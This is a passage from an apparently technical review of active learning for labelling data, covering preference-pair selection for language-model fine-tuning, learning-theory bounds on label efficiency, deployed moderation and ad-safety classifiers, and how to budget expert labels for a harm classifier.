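| IPO | 12.3 | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

With SimPO, the gap methods led by at most 1.5 points, about as much as results varied between seeds. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised the score with random pairs by 12 points, more than any method of choosing pairs did under DPO. This resembles the results on BERT, where improving the training raised the accuracy of random sampling by more than selecting the data did. However, almost all of SimPO's improvement was on AlpacaEval 2. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, changing the pairs helped more than changing the loss.

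Random sampling also needed most of the 60,000 labels to do this well with IPO and SimPO, while the gap methods came close to their best results with far fewer. The gap methods may therefore save more labels than the final scores suggest.

Poorly chosen pairs did more damage with IPO than with DPO. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 75.8% to 0.1% after it was trained on InfoMax's pairs. Those pairs came disproportionately from small, erratic models, whose responses are the hardest to predict. Selecting for uncertainty therefore produced poor training data, much as it did with the unanswerable questions about photographs.

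### Why the two trials from 2026 disagree

Both trials prioritised pairs with a large predicted gap, but one did worse than random selection and the other did much better. The trials differed in several ways.

| | Oh and colleagues | *ActiveUltraFeedback* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | The model in training | 30 other models |
| Estimate of the gap | $s(x,y)$ of the model in training | Ensemble on a frozen reward model |
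| What the algorithm chooses | Prompts and pairs | Pairs only |
| Labels | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Qwen3-235B |
| Measure of success | Win rate according to a judge, with a check on general ability | Benchmarks of the trained models |

Of the possible explanations for the disagreement, only the source of responses has been tested directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reran double reversed Thompson sampling with responses from smaller groups of models. In this experiment, the average gain after DPO was 11.2 points with all 30 models, 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, 7.3 with the 15 smallest, and 1.7 with the 15 largest. The gain with the 15 largest was smaller than random pairs from the full group had achieved.

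When all the responses are good, even the best and the worst are similar, so the method has little contrast to use. Oh and colleagues studied responses from a single model, which are probably even more alike. This lack of contrast is the most plausible explanation for the disagreement, but the test does not settle it, because it did not include responses from a single model or random pairs from the 15 largest models, which might have done just as badly.

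How the gap is estimated could matter too. With 30 varied responses, a rough estimate is good enough. The ensemble's predictions gave a slightly larger gain after DPO than pairing the best and worst responses by the judge's own scores, which requires scoring all 30. Responses from one model would require a much finer estimate, but Oh and colleagues used $s$, which starts at zero and measures only how training has changed the probability of a response. Neither trial used the other's estimate. Giving the ensemble responses from a single model, or using $s$ to choose among responses from 30 models, would separate the effect of the estimate from that of the source.

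Choosing prompts by entropy may also have hurt Oh and colleagues' method. Entropy alone made little difference in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used far fewer labels and simpler tasks.

Online DPO uses the model's own responses because labels on them correct mistakes the model actually makes. Responses from 30 other models provide more contrast, but many show mistakes that the model in training would never make. Generating them took about 600 GPU hours in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared with 32 for the selection loop.

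### Human labels and model labels

Model labels can be more consistent than human ones, which could change which method works best. Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 label 50 pairs twice, and it made the same choice more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, barely more than chance. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% between human labellers in preference studies. If people were equally reliable on every pair, a single human label would match the majority view between 72% and 85% of the time.

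Noisier labels should most harm methods that select pairs of similar quality, because labelers disagree most about those pairs. They should harm gap methods less. If so, the ranking of methods after DPO might well hold with human labels, but none of the three trials that trained language models tested this.

Consistency does not guarantee good training data, either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also tried labelling with a reward model that was more accurate than its judge on RewardBench 2 (83.9% against 74.4%). In early experiments, language models trained on the reward model's labels were significantly worse than those trained on the judge's. Results from one judge may therefore not carry over to another, and are even less likely to carry over to people.

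Using the same judge for labels and evaluation is another problem because a method gets credit for teaching the model whatever that judge prefers. The empty responses that beat real ones are an extreme case. Benchmarks with known correct answers avoid this problem, and the gap methods also improved results on those. Melo and colleagues avoided it by testing against new human comparisons, but they measured only how well the reward model predicted those comparisons.

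## What theory says about when selection can help

The textbook case for active learning is a threshold on a line. Every example is a number between 0 and 1, and its label is positive if it lies above an unknown threshold. A learner can request the label at 0.5, which rules out half of the line, and then keep halving what remains in the same way. Seven labels narrow the threshold to an interval of length 1/128, less than 1% of the line. Random sampling needs on the order of 100 labels for this precision, because 100 random points lie about 1% of the line apart on average.

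Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that binary search generally reaches an error of $\epsilon$ with about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels, while random sampling needs about $1/\epsilon$. Cutting the error by another factor of ten takes three or four more labels with binary search, but random sampling then needs ten times as many labels in total.

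The calculation assumes that no label is wrong. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time, and a single error sends the search into the wrong half with no way back. If three people label each point and their errors are independent, taking the majority raises the 48% to 82%, using 21 labels instead of seven. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) uses repeated labels in a similar way. In its example, the active learner needs only slightly more than $\log N$ labels, while random sampling needs on the order of $N$. Active learning can therefore keep its advantage when labels are noisy, but repetition helps little where labellers split almost evenly, which often happens close to the threshold.

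Binary search also assumes that a single-threshold model fits the data. If the positives form a short interval with negatives on both sides, the search will probably miss them altogether.

### Searching for something rare

Linear classifiers, which people usually train on frozen features, have the same weakness with as few as two features. Suppose 100 examples lie on a circle and exactly one is positive. A straight line can separate any one of them from the other 99, so each negative label rules out only one candidate, and the learner has to check them one by one. Wang and Dughmi use this construction to explain why, in the worst case, choosing from a pool loses its exponential advantage for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions.

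With two-dimensional data, active learning regains its advantage over random sampling if the learner can create its own examples instead of choosing them from a pool. Creating examples is hard with photographs but easier with chatbot responses.

The worst case on the circle is a problem of searching for rare positives. If 1% of cases are positive, random sampling needs about 100 labels per positive, so finding 50 takes about 5,000. Suppose an active learner can select batches that are 20% positive once it has found one. It needs about 100 random labels to find the first positive and about five for each of the other 49. That makes about 345 labels, more than a quarter of which go to finding the first positive.

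*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) argues that a learner cannot avoid this initial labeling when labels are noisy. For normally distributed examples and a class that makes up a share $p$ of them, any learner needs at least on the order of $1/p$ labels, unless it can tolerate an error larger than $p$. This holds even if the learner can invent its own examples.

Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that, without noise, any method that learns from randomly chosen examples can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels on every nontrivial task. This is consistent with the circle example because, on a given task, finding the first positive takes a fixed number of labels, and the savings come afterward. But the theorem only describes what happens as the number of labels grows without limit, and a real labeling budget may run out during the search.

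These calculations fit the larger gains on imbalanced data, such as the rare question category in TREC and the mismatched photographs in Waterbirds. They fit the sky photographs less well, because they count the positives found but don't measure how much the model can learn from them.

### Seeing every class once

Covering all the classes is a milder search problem. With 100 equally common classes, the first random label always shows a new class. When $k$ classes are still missing, the next new one takes $100/k$ labels on average, so the expected total is

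$$\frac{100}{100} + \frac{100}{99} + \dots + \frac{100}{2} + \frac{100}{1} \approx 519$$

Finding the last ten classes takes about 293 of these labels, more than half. If the classes form well-separated clusters in the feature space, an algorithm can choose one example from each cluster to label and find every class with 100 labels, a label efficiency of 5.2.

The calculation fits the large early gains from clustered starts on DINOv2 features, but it overestimates their size. On CIFAR-100, random sampling needed roughly 300 labels to match the accuracy of 100 clustered labels, an efficiency of about 3. Real clusters don't match the classes perfectly, and a classifier with no labels from two of the 100 classes loses only about two points of accuracy. The calculation doesn't apply to the weaker masked autoencoder features, because their clusters don't follow class boundaries.

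Class coverage also helps explain why text benchmarks show smaller gains. AG News has four topics, and random sampling takes only about eight labels to include all four. After that, any further advantage for active learning has to come from choosing better examples within each class.

### Lower error, higher label efficiency

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, derived how large that further advantage should be for logistic regression with two classes. Let $p$ be the probability that the best possible classifier gives to the positive class. How much a label reveals about the position of the boundary is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 1/4 for an example on the boundary and nearly zero for one that the classifier is sure about. Uncertainty sampling picks examples close to the boundary, while random sampling gets the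 average, so

$$\text{label efficiency} \approx \frac{1/4}{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}$$

A calibrated classifier is wrong about an example with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. The other factor lies between 1/2 and 1, so the average of $p(1-p)$ lies between half the error rate and the whole of it. Writing $\text{Err}$ for the lowest error that the classifier can reach with unlimited labels gives

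$$\frac{1}{4\,\text{Err}} < \text{label efficiency} < \frac{1}{2\,\text{Err}}$$

The label efficiency should be between 1 and 2 when the achievable error is 25%. It should be between 5 and 10 when the achievable error is 5%, because the classifier then already predicts most randomly sampled labels correctly and with confidence.

The proof assumes a very large pool, a number of labels that grows without limit, and a calibrated classifier. The version with both bounds also assumes that the data is symmetric about the boundary and that the relevant features are independent of the rest. Mussmann and Liang tested the relationship on 21 tabular datasets, with budgets of 1,000 labels. Label efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with inverse error and was at least 3 whenever the error was below 10%.

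The next table applies the formula to neural networks and pretrained features, which the proof does not cover. The first three rows use experiments by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) that Mussmann and Liang cite. The next two use Gupte and colleagues' experiments with BADGE on frozen features. For these two rows, the error is the one random sampling reached with 2,000 labels. The last row uses Gleave and Irving's reward model trained on all the comparisons.

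| Task | Error | Predicted efficiency | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 25 to 50 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2.5 to 5 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 0.7 to 1.4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, masked autoencoder | 45% | 0.6 to 1.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, DINOv2 | 10% | 2.5 to 5 | 1.8 |
| Pairs of Reddit summaries | 38% | 0.7 to 1.3 | No significant gain |

As the formula predicts, BADGE's efficiency was higher on the features with the lower error. The formula also makes Gleave and Irving's result much less surprising, because uncertainty sampling would help only a little when a model gets 38% of the labels wrong, even if everything else works.

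At low error, however, the formula predicts much higher efficiency than the experiments showed. On ImageNet-100 with DINOv2 features, where random sampling's error was 6.6%, it predicts an efficiency of at least 3.8, but BADGE achieved 1.8. The formula also does not explain why entropy sampling did worse than random sampling on the same features. On CIFAR-100, Chan and colleagues found the opposite of the predicted trend, with pretraining lowering both the error and the efficiency, but they tested only core-set selection and VAAL, to which the theorem does not apply.

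A more recent result suggests that the link between error and efficiency extends beyond logistic regression. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke proved that when no classifier in the chosen class is perfect, the best possible active method always needs fewer labels than random sampling in the leading term of the formula for the number of labels required. The reduction is proportional to the lowest achievable error. Because the result concerns an ideal algorithm, it does not guarantee that uncertainty sampling will do as well. With a small labeling budget, the other terms in the formula may also matter more than the leading one.

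### Noise, weak early models and unlearnable examples

If pretraining lowers the error and lower error raises active learning's efficiency, active learning should work better on pretrained models than it usually does. Label noise is one thing that can cancel the gain, because pretraining cannot remove the error caused by unpredictable labels.

For human preferences, this floor is high. The agreement rates that Melo and colleagues cite imply that a single label differs from the majority view 15% to 28% of the time. Even for a perfect reward model, Mussmann and Liang's formula then gives an efficiency of about 1.7 to 3.3 at the lower noise rate and 0.9 to 1.8 at the higher one. Melo and colleagues' method achieved about 1.5 on Reddit posts, and the formula suggests it would not do much better however large the pretrained model is.

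The formula considers only the average noise level, but uncertainty sampling may select a disproportionate number of ambiguous examples, as Gleave and Irving suspected. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this noise-seeking behaviour and avoids it by letting the classifier abstain on such examples.

It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, flipped up to 30% of the labels in three small tabular datasets, either evenly or more often on hard examples, and ran each comparison 100 times. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling led random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 points over the whole learning curve. On average, it did not fall behind at any noise rate. Concentrating the errors on hard examples reduced the lead by about one point more than spreading them evenly on the breast cancer data, but made no clear difference on the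 other two. The test was fairly mild, though. Every run started with 20 correct labels, and no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, so even the labels on the hardest examples carried some information.

Unreliable early models are another obstacle. In *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, Cui and Lu (2026) analyzed how to split a fixed labeling budget between two stages. Labels for randomly chosen examples train a first linear classifier, the rest of the budget goes to the examples nearest its boundary, and a final classifier trains on everything. Too few random labels lead the first classifier to select poor examples, while too many leave little budget for labeling its selections. The final error is therefore lowest at an intermediate split, and Cui and Lu found the same U-shape when they trained classifiers to detect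 pneumonia in chest X-rays.

In their calculations, the error also peaks when the number of random labels is about equal to the number of features. At that point, the first classifier overfits its few examples, which biases its choices. Adding random labels can therefore worsen the selection before improving it, so a project that tests only one starting size could draw the wrong conclusion about active learning.

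Choosing easy examples instead of uncertain ones does not solve this problem if the same weak classifier has to identify the easy ones. In one of Cui and Lu's settings, examples far from the boundary were better than those near it only when the true boundary was known in advance. This result limits how far the small-budget argument of Hacohen and colleagues applies, but it does not affect their method TypiClust, which finds typical examples without a classifier.

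With better features, a classifier should need fewer labels before it can choose useful examples. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) divides training into three phases. The best examples to label are typical ones in the first phase, ones that broadly cover the data in the second, and uncertain ones in the third. The paper locates the transitions by tracking quantities such as how well the labelled set matches the pool. On CIFAR-100, the transitions came at about 6,700 and 37,900 labels for a network trained from scratch, and at about 700 and 11,000 for frozen features from SimCLR, a form of contrastive pretraining.

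The first shift is close to Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues' finding that pretraining made active learning useful with about a tenth as many labels. But the evidence for the exact boundaries is weak. Machnio and colleagues proved only that the main source of error can change during training, not that it changes twice, and their criterion of fit kept improving when they allowed four or five phases. On DINOv2 features, margin sampling beat random sampling on CIFAR-100 with only 200 labels, far earlier than the last SimCLR phase.

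Unlearnable examples cancel the predicted gain by raising the lowest error the model can reach and by taking up places in the batch. If a model can never answer 25% of a pool, Mussmann and Liang's formula gives an efficiency of only 1 to 2, even before counting the labels wasted on those examples. This fits Karamcheti and colleagues' experiments on visual question answering.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, found a related pattern when choosing which labelled examples to keep for training. Keeping only the hard examples worked better than keeping all of them when data were plentiful and the labels were good, but keeping all of them was better when examples were few or the labels were poor. Their problem is easier than active learning in one respect, because the examples are already labelled.

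### Many features and few labels

Mussmann and Liang's 21 datasets all had fewer than 100 features, so a budget of 1,000 labels gave at least ten per feature. A pretrained model typically has hundreds or thousands of features, and a project may start with 100 labels. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* proves that with so few labels per feature, margin sampling can do worse than random sampling even if every label is correct and the algorithm selects points using the true decision boundary, which rules out label noise and cold start as causes in that case.

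The reason is geometric. Suppose that one feature determines the label, 999 others are irrelevant, and 100 examples have labels. Many different boundaries separate these examples perfectly. The one that training finds is close to an average of the labelled examples, after reversing the sign of the negative ones. On the relevant feature, every example pushes this average in the right direction, by an amount equal to its distance from the true boundary. On the irrelevant features, the pushes are random and only partly cancel. With $d$ features, $n$ labels and an average distance of $m$, the irrelevant features end up with a combined weight, relative to the useful one, of about

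$$\frac{\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}{m}$$

If the relevant feature has a standard deviation of 3 and each of the others has 1, random examples lie 2.4 from the boundary on average. The ratio is then 1.3, and the classifier gets about 13% of new examples wrong. If the algorithm chooses examples a tenth as far from the boundary, the ratio rises to 13 and the error to 43%. The labels of these examples are all correct, but their values on the relevant feature are so small that the irrelevant features outweigh it. When there are far more labels than features, the examples near the boundary determine its position, and margin sampling regains its advantage.

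Experiments on 15 tabular datasets with more than 100 features agreed with the theory. Random sampling was usually better over a wide range of small budgets, and choosing with the boundary learned from the full dataset made margin sampling even worse. Removing the quarter or half of the examples closest to that boundary improved margin sampling, which then often beat random sampling. A practitioner could not do this, because finding that boundary requires all the labels. Avoiding the examples closest to the current model's boundary did not help, and mixing in some random choices still left purely random sampling ahead at many budgets.

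This explains a puzzling result from Hacohen and colleagues, who found that a fully trained network's margins were worse for selecting a new network's examples than the new network's own margins. It also fits Uy's gains, which came from datasets with only 4 to 30 features and budgets of up to 120 labels.

Results on pretrained features match the theory less closely. Margin sampling already beat random sampling on CIFAR-100 when there were fewer labels than DINOv2 features, although it trailed random sampling early on Food101. One possible reason is that the proof requires many examples close to the boundary, and good pretraining moves the classes apart. Waterbirds departs from the theory in another way. The theory's simplified geometry assumes that an example far from the boundary carries the same information as a close one, only more strongly, which is not true of a landbird on land.

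### Fewer labels left to save

Even if selection works as well as before, pretraining changes what it is worth. Halving a need of 10,000 labels saves 5,000, while halving a need of 200 saves 100. If random sampling needs $N$ labels and a method has a label efficiency of $E$, the number saved is

$$N\left(1 - \frac{1}{E}\right)$$

The number of labels active learning saves can never exceed $N$, the number random sampling needs. Suppose pretraining cuts $N$ from 10,000 to 200 and, as Mussmann and Liang's formula would suggest, also raises active learning's efficiency (the ratio of $N$ to the number of labels active learning needs) from 2 to 5. The saving still falls from 5,000 labels to 160. A paper that reported only ratios would show a larger advantage for active learning, even though it would hardly be worth setting up for the team paying for the labels.

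Shrinking savings fit the evidence from images and text, where pretraining or better training usually helped more than selection did. But the calculation cannot explain why a method's label efficiency falls to 1, let alone why active selection did worse than random selection with GPT-5 as the judge. For those results to occur, something must be wrong with the chosen examples or with how the model learns from them.

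The number of labels saved also stays large wherever a pretrained model still needs many labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the gap methods had a label efficiency of only about 1.5 for reward models, but that saved 20,000 labels. Finding rare cases can also still take many labels, because if 1% of cases are positive, a random sample contains about one positive per hundred labels however good the pretrained model is.

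## What this means for spending human labels on alignment

People who have used active learning on text mostly report that it worked. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 researchers and practitioners in language processing, most of them academics. Of these, 120 had used some computational method to cope with a shortage of labelled data, and 63 had used active learning. In a similar survey in 2009, only 20% of respondents had used it. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the newer survey went by personal email to 601 people who had published papers on active learning.

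The respondents who had not used active learning gave mostly practical reasons. About half lacked the expertise, 37% expected it to take too much work to set up, 32% knew of no suitable tool, and a quarter had never heard of active learning, while only 14% doubted that it works.

The survey also collected details of 33 projects since 2020 in which people supplied the labels. Most used uncertainty sampling with small models such as BERT, and only two used a model with more than a billion parameters. Respondents called 91% of the projects successful and said that active learning had been effective in 67%. All but five said without reservation that they would use it again. These are only impressions, since a project that labels its data once can't show how well random sampling would have done.

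### Deployed systems

OpenAI ran that comparison for its moderation system, a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and similar text. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from a pretrained GPT model and 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 samples of real traffic and chose about 2,000 to label, either at random or with their active strategy. The active strategy mixed random samples, samples with a high score for some category, and samples with a score close to 0.5.

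The table converts their percentages into the number of examples that 2,000 labels would be expected to find.

| Category | Random sampling | Active strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 69 | 809 |
| Sexual content | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 10 | 198 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.6 | 13 |

The classifier trained on the active strategy's choices also improved more in every category when tested on real traffic. Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories. The figures for the rarest categories are shaky because the test set had only about 5,500 samples. If it had the same mix as the traffic, about two of those were hateful threats. The experiment also doesn't show which of the streams produced the gain.

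*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports a larger saving for Google's ad-safety classifiers but has no such baseline. Krause and Chang had a language model sort ads into clickbait and harmless ones, then clustered each group separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlapped a harmless one, they picked pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sent them to experts. They fine-tuned the model on the experts' answers and repeated the process five or six times.

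They compared the result with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
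| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The two training sets differed in who labelled them and in how Google chose the examples. The crowd's labels agreed only moderately with the experts', with a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Expert labels on a few hundred randomly chosen ads might therefore have closed part of the gap, although clickbait was so rare in the traffic that the sample would have contained hardly any positives.

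The test examples came from the same selection process as the training examples, which favours the model trained on them. About 40% of the test examples were positive, compared with under 1% of real ads, and kappa depends heavily on the share of positives. A classifier that catches 80% of clickbait and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ads has a kappa of 0.77 if 40% of the ads are clickbait and 0.22 if 1% are.

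*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that decides which products a language model can label directly, which need longer reasoning and which should go to a person. The paper includes no test of label efficiency, so it supports sending difficult cases to people but doesn't show that the resulting labels make better training data.

### When selection pays for itself

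Selection takes computing time, and whether that matters depends on the price of a label. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, each cycle of selection and training took about 181 seconds on one H200 GPU with active selection and 9 with random selection. Suppose the GPU costs $4 an hour and each cycle uses 64 labels, the batch size in training. Computing then costs 0.31 cents per label with active selection and 0.016 cents with random selection.

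Let $c$ be the price of a label, and let $g_a$ and $g_r$ be the computing cost per label with active and random selection. If random sampling needs $N$ labels and active selection saves a share $s$ of them, the total costs are $N(c+g_r)$ and $(1-s)N(c+g_a)$. Active selection is cheaper when

$$s > \frac{g_a - g_r}{c + g_a}$$

The table gives this break-even saving for four assumed prices. The last column shows a less favourable case where each cycle yields only one label.

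| Source of label | Price in dollars | Saving needed, 64 labels per cycle | Saving needed, one label per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 0.001 | 72% | 95% |
| Expensive model | 0.01 | 23% | 91% |
| Crowd worker | 1 | 0.3% | 16% |
| Expert | 50 | 0.006% | 0.4% |

The twentyfold difference in computing time hardly matters when experts provide the labels. Even at one label per cycle, selection needs to save only eight of 2,000 labels to cover its computing cost. When a cheap model provides the labels, selection has to save nearly three-quarters of them, more than most methods saved in the preference trials. A method that needs more labels than random sampling also costs more, whatever the price of a label.

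When experts do the labeling, the larger cost is the time spent building the system. If an engineer takes 40 hours at 100 dollars an hour, the setup costs as much as 80 expert labels, so selection must save 4% of a 2,000-label budget to break even. With crowd labels at 1 dollar each, the setup would cost twice as much as the whole budget. Waiting between rounds is a smaller problem. If an expert spends five minutes on each item, a batch of 64 takes about three minutes to select and more than five hours to label. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, over half of the respondents would accept waiting up to a day.

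### A budget of 2,000 expert labels

Suppose a team wants a classifier that flags harmful responses from a chatbot. It has a large pool of logged responses, about 1% of them harmful, a pretrained model to start from, and money for 2,000 expert labels. One reasonable division is:

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Random sample for evaluation | 500 |
| First training batch, spread over clusters | 200 |
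| Search for harmful responses | 700 |
| Repeat labels on ambiguous cases | 300 |
| Random training examples, as a check | 300 |

No experiment has tested this exact division. The numbers come from effect sizes in earlier experiments and the arithmetic below, and a different harm rate would change them.

**Evaluation.** Accuracy on examples that a model selected for being difficult or suspicious is a poor guide to accuracy in use, because those examples don't represent the traffic. With 500 randomly sampled labels and a true accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 points. But that sample would contain only about five harmful responses, far too few to measure what share of harmful responses the classifier catches.

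A team can reduce this problem by sampling with known but unequal probabilities. Suppose a rough classifier flags 5% of responses, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. The team could label 250 flagged responses and 250 others, then weight each group's harm rate by its share of the traffic. It would expect to find about 40 harmful responses, compared with five in a random sample of 500, and the standard error of the estimated harm rate would fall from 0.45 to 0.30 percentage points. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the best sampling probabilities for comparing language models on a fixed budget, using either past preferences or a model judge to estimate how people will answer.

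Unequal sampling still makes it hard to measure how many harmful responses the classifier misses. Each unflagged response in the example represents many others, so one harmful response among the 250 would add 0.38 percentage points to an estimated harm rate of about 1%. A plain random sample is also easier to reuse when the team's definition of harm changes, because it doesn't depend on an old classifier.

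For the first batch, the team could have a language model roughly label the pool, as Google did, then take 100 examples from clusters of apparently harmful responses and 100 from clusters of apparently harmless ones. Clustered first batches helped greatly in Gupte and colleagues' experiments, but probably in large part because they covered many more classes. With two classes, clustering mainly helps the team find different kinds of harm, and only if the features separate them. Clusters of chatbot responses may instead follow the subject of the conversation, so the first batch is small.

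**Search** is the strongest case for active learning and gets the largest share of the labels. At a harm rate of 1%, labeling 700 random responses would turn up about seven harmful ones, while a search whose batches are 20% harmful would turn up 140. The team could split each round between the highest-scoring responses and those scored closest to 0.5, much as Markov and colleagues did. Markov and colleagues also used each sample's metadata to reweight the selected samples in proportion to the square root of the sample count, which made the selection more varied.

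The main objection is that a search guided by a classifier finds more of what the classifier already detects. Experts will never see a new kind of harm that the classifier scores near zero. Markov and colleagues therefore also had people try to fool the classifier and added synthetic examples of rare categories. Some of the 700 labels should go to responses that testers deliberately provoke.

Enriched training data can also lead a classifier to learn misleading associations. Among the OpenAI training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were undesired and four were safe, and the classifier began to flag the phrase even when it appeared alone. The predicted probabilities are also too high. If 20% of the training examples are harmful but only 1% of the traffic is, a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to about a 4% chance of harm in use. This correction assumes that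 the selected examples are otherwise typical of their class. That is unlikely after a search, so the team should check the corrected probabilities on the random sample.

**Repeat labels.** The 300 repeat labels would give 150 doubtful cases two more opinions each. A pair of experts rated each of Google's selected examples, and Krause and Chang report that selection reliably beat crowdsourced data only when agreement between the experts exceeded a kappa of about 0.8. Markov and colleagues looked for labelling errors by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and comparing its predictions with the labels in the other half. They audited some of the disagreements and, if more than 30% were errors, had all the disagreements relabelled.

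Repeat labels correct few mistakes. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 94% of the time. On 150 cases, that fixes about 13 labels but requires 300 extra ones. If the cases are so ambiguous that each expert matches the majority view among experts only 60% of the time, it fixes about seven. Repeat labels are more useful for finding out whether experts really disagree, in which case the team can rewrite its instructions or train on the split vote. If the first 50 cases show no real disagreement, the rest of this money should go to new examples.

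To check whether selection beats random sampling, the team trains one model on the 300 random examples and another on the first 300 from the clusters and the search, then compares them on the evaluation sample. The comparison is necessary because earlier experiments don't reliably show whether a selection method will help on a new task. The team then adds the random labels to the training set, so they keep most of their value.

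With 500 test labels, however, the comparison can detect only large differences. If the two models disagree on 10% of the sample, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points, so a gain or loss of less than about 3 points could be due to chance. Many of the gains in the benchmarks were smaller than that, so the team can use the check to catch a method that fails badly but not to confirm a typical gain. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when 99% of responses are harmless, so the team should compare the models on the flagged part of the evaluation sample too.

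### Fewer and better labels

The team could also buy cheaper labels, or spend more on each one. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. The weak labels came from a much smaller language model and cost a tenth as much as the high-quality ones. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama on the weak labels first and then on the high-quality ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

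Weak labels alone worked best with a budget of 64 units or less, and a mix of weak and high-quality labels worked best at 256 to 512 units. From about 1,000 units, it was best to spend almost all of the budget on high-quality labels. At 1,025 units, 30% of the labels in the best mix were weak, but they took only about 4% of the budget. If an expert label costs one unit, a 2,000-label budget is well within the range that favored high-quality labels.

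The next table compares two additions to the basic method. One used uncertainty sampling to choose which examples got high-quality labels, and the other put two labelled examples in the model's prompt during fine-tuning. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over three tasks.

| Budget | Basic method | With uncertainty sampling | With two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 | 60 | 63 |
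| 65 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| 257 | 77 | 79 | 77 |
| 1,025 | 82 | 82 | 84 |
| 4,097 | 87 | 87 | 88 |

Uncertainty sampling could not help at the two smallest budgets because the best mixture contained no high-quality labels to choose. It gained 2 points at 257 units, about one and a half standard errors with three runs, and nothing at 1,025. Adding two examples to the prompt cost almost nothing and helped more than uncertainty sampling at most budgets.

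These thresholds probably fall as models grow. On a set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 high-quality labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples. A team whose definition of harm matches a concept the model has already learned may need far fewer than 2,000 labels. But Mallen and Belrose did not test methods meant to exceed 99% accuracy, which a harm classifier may need. It is also unclear whether labels from a small model resemble those of a hurried person, whose mistakes follow a different pattern.

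Teams can also choose which kind of human judgement to collect. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats this choice as a sampling problem. Each example has some probability of receiving a human label, a human preference between AI outputs, or neither, and the method sets these probabilities to make the final estimate as precise as possible within the budget. It first needs a small labelled set to set them, which also uses some of the budget.

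### Dividing labels between people and models

A model can label the easy comparisons and leave the rest to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed a way to find the ones a model probably got wrong:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every preference pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, and each pair gets a score equal to the reward of the response labelled as better minus the reward of the other.
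3. Pairs with a high score keep their labels. Pairs with a strongly negative score have their labels reversed without human review, since the reward model confidently contradicts them.
4. People label doubtful pairs, starting from the cutoff for automatic reversal.
5. The reward model trains again on the human labels and the trusted model labels, and the process repeats.

On Reddit summaries and a set of chatbot conversations, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. At that rate, 2,000 expert labels would cover about 30,000 pairs. Language models trained with DPO on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data.

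The method relies on the labelling model's mistakes looking unusual. If the model makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns it as a rule, gives those pairs high scores and never sends them to people. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models shared an error of this kind, overrating lists. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the high-scoring pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 30 of 30,000 pairs. If 5% of the trusted labels were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about one time in five. A few hundred random human labels would give much better protection.

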